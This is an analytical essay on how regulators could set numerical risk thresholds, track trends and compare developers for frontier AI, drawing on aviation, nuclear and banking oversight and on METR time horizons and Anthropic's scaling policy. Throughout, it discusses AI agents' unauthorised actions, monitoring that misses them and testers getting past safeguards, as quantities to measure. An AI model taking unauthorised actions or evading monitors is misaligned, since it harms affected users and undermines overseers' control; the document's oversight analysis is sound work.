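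Nobody can watch a single aircraft long enough to check a disaster rate of one in a billion, so regulators limit a more frequent event that leads to disaster. A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean may be hours from an airport when one engine stops, and must then rely on the other. US rules therefore limit the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over twelve months, and the limit is stricter for airlines that fly farther from land. The last column below shows how often both engines would fail on a ten-hour flight if the airline were exactly at the limit and the failures were independent.

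| Longest permitted diversion on one engine | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million flights |
| 3 hours | 0.03 | 1 in 19 million flights |
| More than 3 hours (calculated for 4) | 0.02 | 1 in 31 million flights |

The weak point is the assumption that the engines fail independently, because bad fuel or a maintenance error can stop both. An airline that exceeds the limit must therefore review its operations for common causes, but it doesn't automatically lose its permission to fly the route. This is sensible because an airline with five such aircraft may fly only 45,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would put it over the strictest limit.

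A regulator could limit unauthorised actions by AI agents in the same way. In an invented example, it tolerates a 1% chance a year that a given developer's agents cause a disaster of some defined size. The developer runs a billion sessions a year. Monitoring misses one unauthorised action in ten, one in a thousand of those missed reaches a critical system, and one in a hundred of those leads to the disaster.

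highest acceptable rate = 0.01 ÷ (1,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01) = 10 per million sessions

Of the six developers in the earlier example, only C, with 9, would pass. If the last probability were one in ten, the limit would fall to 1 per million and all six would fail. If it were one in a thousand, the limit would be 100 and even F, with 35, would pass. The NRC had 25 risk models in which engineers had estimated such probabilities, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for AI to within a factor of ten.

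The regulator must also decide whether to limit risk per session or per company. With a 1% limit per company, a developer with ten billion sessions would need a threshold of 1 per million, ten times stricter than its smaller rival's. Aviation rules limit risk per flight-hour, so the number of accidents they tolerate grows as people fly more.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

For the most serious events a developer may have none to report, but a clean record still limits how high the rate can be. If each session independently has a chance p of an incident, the chance of none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

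p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n

A developer with no incidents in 300,000 sessions can be 95% confident that its rate is below 10 per million. One incident would raise the bound to about 16 per million. An aircraft maker would need three billion flight-hours without a failure to show by experience alone that its failure rate is below one in a billion flight-hours.

Requiring a record with no incidents would often fail developers whose true rate is within the limit. A developer with a true rate of 5 per million, half the limit, would get through 300,000 sessions without an incident only 22% of the time. One with a true rate of 1 per million would pass 74% of the time. If the regulator instead required 474,000 sessions and allowed one incident, it would have the same confidence in the result, and the developer with a rate of 1 per million would pass 92% of the time.

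The bound applies only to incidents that somebody would have noticed. If monitoring catches half of all incidents, the true bound is 6 ÷ n. The bound also holds only if the model and its uses stay the same. A developer with five million agent sessions a day would need 60 days to show a rate below one in 100 million. OpenAI's top models in 2026 lasted 68 days on average, so a developer replacing models at that pace would have the evidence only shortly before the next replacement.

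Banks have the same difficulty with borrowers who almost never default. Under the Basel Committee's international standards, a bank that uses its own models must assume that a company has at least a 0.05% chance of defaulting each year, even if it has never defaulted. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a more informative method in 2005. A bank knows that its best borrowers are no riskier than its worst ones, so it can use the clean record of the worst ones as evidence that the best ones are safe.

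An AI developer could use the same reasoning if it knew that agents with permission to change files were at least as risky as agents that could only read them. If it saw no incidents in 100,000 read-only sessions and 900,000 sessions with write access, it could use all one million sessions to set an upper bound of 3 incidents per million on the read-only rate. The read-only sessions alone would give a bound of 30 per million.

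### Starting from similar systems

A new rocket has no flight record, but the US Federal Aviation Administration needs an estimate of its failure probability before it can license a launch. If the rocket has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must account for all previous flights of rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. Once it has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own flights.

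An analyst can combine the older record with a new rocket's own launches simply by treating the older record as a small number of imaginary flights. Suppose that 40% of comparable new rockets failed, and the analyst gives that record the weight of five flights, two of them failures. Before the first launch, the estimated chance of failure is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. After three successes it is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, and after ten it is 2 ÷ 15, or 13%. If the first launch fails instead, the estimate rises to 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. A larger weight would make the estimate change more slowly.

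Based on the estimate from the GPT-5 series, an old AI model's record should count as about three events when it is used as the starting value for a new model's event rate. If the old model caused an event once in 100 million sessions, its record would outweigh the new model's own until the new model had run about 300 million sessions.

Choosing a comparison is harder when the product is new. The closest match for an agent that runs a company's email might be a chatbot, a coding agent or a human assistant with the same access, and their error rates could be very different. Before any data arrive, a regulator can write down which comparison it chose and how much weight that comparison will get, so that others can dispute both decisions and the agent's own record can gradually replace the comparison.

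### Pairing danger with protection

The risk from an AI model depends on what it could help someone do and on how well its developer prevents that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold for each. A key risk indicator measures the danger, usually by testing the model's abilities, and a key control indicator measures the protection, such as how many users jailbreak the model each month. Once a tolerable level of risk is set, each level of danger requires a minimum level of protection. Under the framework, a developer that can't provide that protection must stop development until it can.

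Their fictional example concerns Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, its developer must keep the model's weights at a specified level of security, so that the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. The arithmetic behind such a pair is simple:

share of the risk that protection must remove = 1 − (tolerated risk ÷ risk without protection)

If experts thought that a model scoring 60% would create a 5% annual risk without safeguards, the safeguards would have to remove 80% of that risk to bring it down to 1%. For a stronger model with a 20% risk, they would have to remove 95%. But if the experts could say only that the first model's risk was between 2% and 15%, the required reduction would be anywhere from 50% to 93%.

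Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts over several rounds about which tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by, say, ten percentage points. Results on a test built from those tasks would correspond to a level of risk, unlike ordinary benchmark scores. But they acknowledge in a footnote that numerical links between capabilities and risks remain hard to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats such links as a standard for companies to meet. Its grading criteria include a numerical tolerance for each kind of risk and, for every danger threshold, a matching numerical threshold for the protections on the deployed model.

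Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define tolerable risks and use them to help choose capability thresholds, then to rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What happened to Anthropic's capability levels

Anthropic published the first capability thresholds of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold.

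Anthropic's first policy included a numerical safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer", for growth in the computing power behind a model. In an October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. By February 2026 the company also said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research took more subjective judgement than it would like.

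Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly. It could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It backed a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

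Anthropic's two further reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. The policy replaces the earlier detailed levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

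Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is still partly numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the effective computing power behind models normally grew ninefold in a year, twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one.

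"Normal" here is a baseline from the industry's own past. To cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The first figure is a guess because AI already helps significantly with the research, and it becomes harder to make each year as AI does more.

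The threshold's wording has also changed several times. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a further update to the threshold.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier it had written in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the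 other is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast gives more warning than waiting for a measurement, but outsiders then have no figure to check.

### Halting at a fixed time horizon

Critics have made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which is a model that outperforms the best human researchers, or progress between model generations that stays five times faster than before for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress before reaching the threshold. OpenAI also has no agreed unit for that progress. Even for the efficiency of pre-training algorithms, one of the better-measured trends, Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

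One critic has instead proposed halting development at a single threshold, when METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) reaches two months of a skilled person's work. An independent body would do the measuring. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts, but conceded that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

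An arbitrary limit is less of a problem when the measure grows exponentially. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the critic estimates, setting the limit at one month instead of two would bring the halt forward by three and a half months, and setting it at four would delay it by the same amount. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 20 working hours to two months (about 330 working hours) in four doublings, or about 14 months.

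The link between a two-month horizon and danger is harder to establish. The critic argues that a model able to do publishable research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. That is plausible, but the threshold doesn't account for a developer's safeguards, so it would stop careful and careless companies at the same point. A rule that halts all of a company's research needs better evidence than one that sends in investigators, and so far no one has shown that the danger starts at two months.

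### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main objection to all these AI thresholds is that no accepted model connects the indicators to harm, so a developer could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. The invented calculation above shows how easy that would be, since changing one unknown probability tenfold was enough to pass or fail all six developers.

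Campos and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they decide how much protection is enough, but outsiders can't see what that level is. Writing down a number in advance lets critics challenge it and makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a model's results, that the risk was acceptable all along. Koessler and colleagues count the second effect among the main advantages of risk thresholds.

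The NRC's record partly supports this reply. Its 80% threshold for drill participation came from bad arithmetic and inferred data, yet it has given inspectors and operators the same definition of a problem for 25 years. However, weak plants are more likely to go unnoticed than they would be with a 93% threshold. The agency corrected its numbers for worker protection within about a year because operators sent it the data, but it never replaced the drill threshold, which inspectors had doubted from the start. A provisional number is therefore much safer if the regulator decides at the outset when to review it and what data firms must supply by then.

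How the threshold is used matters even more. If crossing it starts an inquiry, a badly placed threshold wastes some of the investigators' time or delays them. But if developers below it are excused from scrutiny, a badly placed one can let a dangerous model go unexamined, and the objection is then much stronger than the reply.

Even a precise numerical threshold would not have solved Anthropic's problem with biology, because no available test could show whether its models had crossed it. Anthropic assumed that they might have and applied the stronger safeguards. A regulator could require the same of every developer and set a numerical threshold for the safeguards, such as the number of hours skilled testers need to get past them. Testers can measure that for each new model within days, without waiting for a laboratory trial.

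## Can a trend be read while the systems keep changing, and when should a baseline be redrawn?

A firm can get steadily worse for a year without crossing a threshold, so a regulator also has to watch which way the firm's results are moving. With frontier AI, the trends to watch are one model's results over its life, one firm's results across successive models, and the results of the whole industry. These trends can move in opposite directions.

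In a hypothetical example, a developer's agents start with 10 unauthorised actions per million sessions and reach 14 four months later, as customers give them riskier work. The next model goes from 8 to 12, and the one after that from 6 to 10. Each model's rate rises while it is in service, but the firm's average falls from 12 to 10 to 8. If its rivals' averages halve over the same year, the firm is falling behind them despite its improvement. An investigator needs a model's own record to tell whether customers are using it more dangerously. To judge whether the firm is getting better at building models, the investigator should compare them at the same age, because otherwise the firm's rate would rise whenever it went a long time without a release.

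### Eight incidents, then sixteen

Serious incidents are so rare that a regulator may be unable to confirm a real deterioration before the model is replaced. Suppose a model has 8 serious incidents in four months and its successor has 16 in the next four, with the same number of sessions. If the two were equally safe, each of the 24 incidents would be equally likely to come from either, and the chance of 16 or more coming from the successor would be 0.076. This one-sided p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so by that standard the regulator can't rule out luck.

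If the true rate had doubled, a comparison of this size would find a significant difference at the 0.05 level only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 20 incidents from the older model, or ten months of data at two a month. If the firm replaced its models every two months, the counts would be more like 4 and 8, and the p-value would be 0.19.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the older model's short record. If the regulator knew that 8 incidents was normal, 16 would be alarming, because chance would produce a count that high less than once in a hundred times. A longer record helps. If the firm's previous six models had 48 incidents in 24 months at a steady rate, the p-value for 16 in the next four months would fall to 0.016.

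Rates don't stay steady from one model to the next. In OpenAI's replay study, the rate of disallowed content typically changed about 1.5-fold at each replacement. If serious incidents behave the same way, roughly one replacement in eight would double the rate. Each doubling would still be a real deterioration, but the regulator should expect several a year among six developers.

### Adding up the evidence

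Factories and hospitals look for small, lasting changes with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Each month the analyst takes the number of incidents, subtracts an allowance slightly above the normal number, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + this month's incidents − allowance)

The chart gives an alarm when the running total reaches a control limit. If two incidents a month is normal and four would be worrying, the best allowance for random counts is (4 − 2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2), or about 3. If the months after a release bring 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 incidents, subtracting 3 each month gives running totals of 0, 2, 1, 4 and 5. A limit of 5 then gives an alarm in the fifth month, although no single month looked dramatic.

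The analyst chooses the limit by its average run length, which *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) defines as the mean number of plotted points before the first alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The table gives both values for this example. Its last row is for a chart in which each month is evaluated separately.

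| Rule for an alarm | False alarms, one developer | False alarms, six developers | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total reaches 3 | One in 37 months | One in 6 months | 3.3 months |
| Running total reaches 5 | One in 188 months | One in 31 months | 5.2 months |
| Any month with 7 or more incidents | One in 221 months | One in 37 months | 9.0 months |

The CUSUM detects changes much faster than the memoryless chart, and *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found the same in records of escalator faults. By the sixteenth observation, the CUSUM had crossed even a limit that allows only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The memoryless chart never gave an alarm, even with a limit that allows one false alarm in 50.

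The CUSUM is still slow for AI. With a limit of 5, it would have only a 20% chance of catching a doubling within two months and a 52% chance within four. OpenAI keeps a top model for about two months. A lower limit shortens the delay, but a regulator that tracked 20 indicators at each of six developers with a limit of 3 would get about three false alarms a month.

Larger changes show up sooner. If incidents rose fourfold, to eight a month, the chart with a limit of 5 would give an alarm in the first month more than half the time. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in simulated patient records. However, the analyst has to choose the allowance before knowing how large the change will be. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), on detecting rising failure rates at hospitals, reports that a wrong guess can delay the alarm, and proposes a chart that estimates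 the size of the change from the data.

A regulator could partly solve this problem by keeping one chart for each firm and carrying the total over from model to model. If the total restarted at zero with every release, most doublings in the incident rate would never reach the limit. A continuous chart would show a lasting doubling after two or three releases, and by then the more likely cause would be the way the firm builds and tests its models. The regulator could also chart a less serious kind of incident that happens more often. At 200 incidents a month, a doubling would be clear within days.

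### METR's time horizon

The best-developed trend for the industry as a whole is METR's time horizon, the measure behind the proposal to halt development at two months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's length:

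ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(horizon ÷ length)

The horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is 320 minutes, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a ten-hour one. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, measured on METR's original 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1, with 228 tasks, and put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. At 131 days the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, and at the ends of the interval it would grow fivefold or elevenfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on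 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives a doubling time of four months.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that depended on task length would change the growth rate, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to better people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that.

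Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing the method. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

### When the tasks run out

The curve can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails enough tasks. In version 1.1, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those; the rest are estimates. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysts' small decisions also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake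 in March, the estimated horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Analysts who extend the trend therefore leave out models measured above 16 hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does. This probably makes progress look a little slower than it is, because a model with a true horizon of 16 hours is kept if its estimate is too low and dropped if its estimate is too high.

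METR published its next update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the old scale, but the open-ended ones measure something it left out, so a regulator would do better to track the two separately.

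Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the trend describes real work. He compared estimates derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate, but he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations implied. His benchmark figures are converted from another index, and four months is a short time to measure growth. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which practical danger grows.

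### A baseline for the pace

A baseline for the level of a quantity that grows this fast is out of date almost as soon as someone calculates it. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, a little over five hours, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled it within three months. A regulator that flagged any model above the previous year's range would flag every leading model, even if progress had continued at its usual rate. The growth rate stays the same from year to year unless something unusual happens, so a change in it is informative.

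A rate is harder to measure than a level. To compare this year's growth with last year's, an analyst needs the horizon at the start, middle and end of the two years. Version 1.1 gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. If all three horizons are that uncertain and their errors are independent, the change in pace has a standard error of

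√(1² + 2² + 1²) × 0.54 = 1.3 doublings a year

The middle horizon counts double because it is used in both years. Normal growth is 2.8 doublings a year, so a pace twice as fast would add another 2.8, which is about two standard errors and only just detectable. A pace 50% faster than normal would be too small a change to distinguish from noise. In practice the errors partly cancel, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

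Reading a trend also requires equal multiples of the time horizon to mean equal progress, and on METR's scale they don't always. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models, letting the difficulty of tasks for AI vary with task length along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. A regulator could instead use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which can outlast any one of its benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units are harder to interpret than hours of work.

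Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on a baseline, since one way to meet it is for progress to reach twice its normal pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that pace from inside the company, using an internal version of the Epoch index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She may well be right, but the range extends well below and well above a doubling. Outsiders can't narrow it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence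 that METR found most informative.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, its pace of growth will look normal even on the day a model becomes dangerous. So a regulator with a baseline for the pace still needs an absolute threshold for the horizon itself.

### When the whole fleet improves

Reactors pose the opposite problem, because the machines hardly change but their results have changed a great deal. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviews 25 years of data.

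| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Indicator results outside Green, yearly average | 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |
| Inspection findings outside Green, yearly average | About 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| Significant accident precursors per year | Down about 60% over 25 years |
| Scrams, yearly average | Since 2020, about half the level of the first five years |

Before relying on these trends, the staff checked whether something other than safety could explain them. Thirteen reactors had closed and four had started or restarted, but the results per reactor were essentially the same. Part of the fall in findings came from a change to the NRC's security thresholds. The staff gave less weight to findings of very low significance, because their number had varied with how inspectors read the rules and with the pandemic. They trusted the scram data more, although scrams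 had risen slightly toward the end of the period.

NRC staff had planned to start with a new set of indicators. They dropped the idea soon after a meeting at which industry representatives said the NRC already had the plant data it needed, and decided to review the existing indicators one at a time from January 2026. They proposed cutting inspections instead, and the commissioners approved the cuts on 25 March. Each site needed about 2,165 hours of baseline inspection a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the changes. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction at 38%, which includes the cuts approved in March, changes made in 2025 and security changes that were still proposals at the time.

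The fleet improved, the thresholds stayed the same and inspectors' hours fell. There is a good case for tightening the thresholds instead. The threshold between Green and White was meant to pick out roughly the worst 5% of plants, and it can't do that once nearly every result is Green. Suppose a plant that normally has one scram every two years worsens until it averages one a year. It would have the four scrams needed for White in only about one year in fifty. If the threshold were 2 instead of 3, three scrams would be enough, and the plant would cross it in about one year in twelve. A plant still performing normally would cross it in about one year in seventy, so there would be few extra false alarms.

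However, an operator that spends money to reduce scrams and then faces a stricter standard might reasonably spend less next time. A scram is also no more dangerous to the core than it was in 2000, and if anything is less so, because operators have modified their plants to reduce the consequences of equipment failures. In tests before the launch, the staff also found that a threshold of 2 flagged more plants without separating good plants from bad ones any better, although those tests used results from the 1990s, when scrams were more common.

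Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different uses of a threshold. A threshold that triggers penalties or extra inspections should stay at the level set by the risk analysis until the risk changes. A second threshold could follow the fleet's recent results and prompt only a question from the resident inspector. An operator would then lose little by improving, and the NRC would still notice a plant that had slipped from excellent to average.

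Cutting inspections is a riskier response to good results than leaving a threshold alone, because the inspections may be partly responsible for those results. The NRC staff also recommended dropping the separate procedure for checking the indicators that operators report, and moving its main parts into other inspections, because it had found few problems. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners allowed for a reversal if safety performance shows "a significant decline", but they didn't define one. They asked for an assessment of the combined effects, with a target date of December 2028.

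Two years of data may not be enough to tell whether the rate has changed. If the fleet had 50 scrams a year and the rate rose by 20%, there would be 120 in two years instead of 100, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven.

Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur have raised a similar worry about the NRC's wider reforms, which cover 47 regulations. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for the baseline data against which the agency would measure changes in safety, and what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed. They were mainly concerned with new radiation rules and mentioned the "rebaselined" oversight process only in passing, but both questions apply to it too. A regulator that writes down the answers before relaxing a rule has less room to decide later that a bad result was normal.

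### When rivals set the baseline

In AI, the pressure may instead be towards looser baselines. Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools, including rivals' models, already allow. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

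The argument for judging risk this way is that withholding help from a criminal protects nobody if a rival's model offers the same help. This holds for misuse, where the attacker can switch models, but only if the rival's model is as useful and as easy to get. The argument fails for accidents, because when one company's agent breaks into someone's system, the victim is harmed just as much even if other companies' agents do the same.

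If each developer may match the weakest model on the market, the baseline is also the industry's worst case rather than its normal range. Suppose skilled testers need 40, 35, 30, 30, 25 and 5 hours to get past the safeguards of six developers. The median is 30 hours, but the standard is 5. The NRC's staff rejected a baseline set at the mean plus two standard deviations because it had a milder form of this fault. And if anybody can download the weakest model's weights, its developer can't recall it, so the standard will stay at 5 hours even after that developer's next model reaches 30.

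A regulator can limit how much the baseline shifts by fixing it to a date. Each developer would compare its model with what was available on, say, 1 January. Only the regulator could move that date, and it would first have to publish its evidence that the danger had changed.

### Rules for redrawing

METR's move to version 1.1 shows how to change a measure without losing the trend. METR gave the new measure its own version number, listed the changes (73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 updated), and published the old and new results together. It had also switched testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to separate the two effects. It found that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the difference.

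METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. It ran two models on the new tasks just before their developers withdrew them. A regulator should therefore compare the old and new tasks on several models while those models are still in service. METR's horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55% and one GPT-4 estimate fell by 57%, so no single factor would convert old results into new ones.

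The same goes for incident counts. Suppose that Developer A, from the earlier example, installs better monitoring and runs the old and new systems on the same sessions for one quarter. The old system detects 11 confirmed unauthorised actions per million sessions and the new one detects 22. A threshold of 17 on the old measure then corresponds to about 34 on the new one. Each conversion adds some error. If the errors are independent and about 10% each, the series will be uncertain by about a third after ten conversions.

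Thresholds and measures should also carry an expiry date, and for a growing quantity the regulator can calculate one:

time left = log₂(ceiling ÷ current level) × doubling time

METR's tasks have a ceiling of 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach the ceiling about 208 days later, in June 2026, and METR posted its warning in May. A regulator that does this calculation when it adopts a measure knows when the replacement has to be ready and can start the overlap a few months earlier. If the replacement is late, the old threshold should stay in force, but a result within it should no longer excuse a firm from scrutiny.

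Redrawing a baseline between those dates is justified when firms change how they measure or report the indicator, when results become so good or so bad that the indicator no longer distinguishes between firms, or when normal performance has changed lastingly and the regulator can explain why. An unexplained run of bad results is a reason to investigate. If the regulator recalculated the baseline every four months from the latest data, the firm with 8 incidents and then 16 would have a baseline of 16 before anyone had confirmed the rise. The regulator should leave the suspect period out of the new baseline until the investigation is over.

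## Can competitors be compared fairly, and can the results be published?

Differences between two developers' incident rates partly reflect differences in their customers, products and investigators. In the six-developer example, Developer F confirmed 35 unauthorised actions per million agent sessions and Developer A confirmed 12, but F could still be the safer of the two.

### Adjusting for type of use

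Suppose developers A and F each ran 100 million agent sessions in the quarter. Some sessions were read-only, meaning the agent could look things up but not change anything. Others were unattended, meaning the agent worked alone and had permission to alter files and accounts. F sells mainly to businesses that want unattended agents, while most of A's customers ask questions.

| | Developer A | Developer F |
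|---|---|---|
| Read-only sessions | 90 million | 50 million |
| Incidents in them | 450 | 200 |
| Rate per million | 5 | 4 |
| Unattended sessions | 10 million | 50 million |
| Incidents in them | 750 | 3,300 |
| Rate per million | 75 | 66 |
| Raw rate, all sessions | 12 | 35 |
| Rate adjusted to a common mix | 19.0 | 16.4 |

F has the lower rate in both kinds of session. Its raw rate is nearly three times A's only because half of its sessions are unattended, compared with a tenth of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The last row removes the effect of the mix by direct standardisation, which applies each developer's own rates to the same standard mix of sessions, here 80% read-only and 20% unattended:

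A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 75 = 19.0

F: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 66 = 16.4

F would rank ahead under any mix because it is better at both kinds of work. If its read-only rate were 8 instead of 4, F would rank ahead only if more than a quarter of the standard sessions were unattended. The regulator should therefore choose the mix before it sees the results.

Direct standardisation works badly for small developers. At A's rate, a firm with 20,000 unattended sessions would have one or two incidents in them on average, so its own rate would be mostly noise. The regulator can instead apply reference rates to the firm's own sessions to get an expected number of incidents, as the Bristol experts did for deaths, and then divide the actual number by it. At A's rates, F's sessions would have produced 50 × 5 + 50 × 75 = 4,000 incidents. F had 3,500, which gives a ratio of 0.88. These ratios compare each firm with the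 reference, but they are not strictly comparable with one another, because each reflects the firm's own mix of sessions.

Some differences should stay in the comparison. If F's agents ask the user before deleting anything and the regulator adjusts for that, F gets no credit for the safeguard. A sensible rule is to adjust for differences that come from customers but not for those that come from the developer's decisions. Unattended work is hard to classify, because customers ask for it but the developer chooses to sell it. F's agents also did more harm in total, whatever the adjusted rate shows. A regulator needs the adjusted rate to judge how carefully F builds its agents and the raw count to judge how much danger F creates.

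### Adjusting for how hard firms look

A regulator can correct for differences in monitoring by staging incidents in each developer's logs and counting how many the developer catches. Suppose it stages 200 for each developer, and F catches 140 (70%) while A catches 40 (20%). Dividing each raw rate by the share caught gives a true rate of 50 per million for F and 60 for A.

With 200 staged incidents, these estimates have a 95% margin of about six percentage points either way, so F's true rate is probably between 46 and 55 and A's between 47 and 83. The regulator couldn't say which firm was worse, but it would know that A's apparent advantage was not real. Staged incidents also have to resemble real ones, because monitoring that catches an obvious break-in may miss a subtle one.

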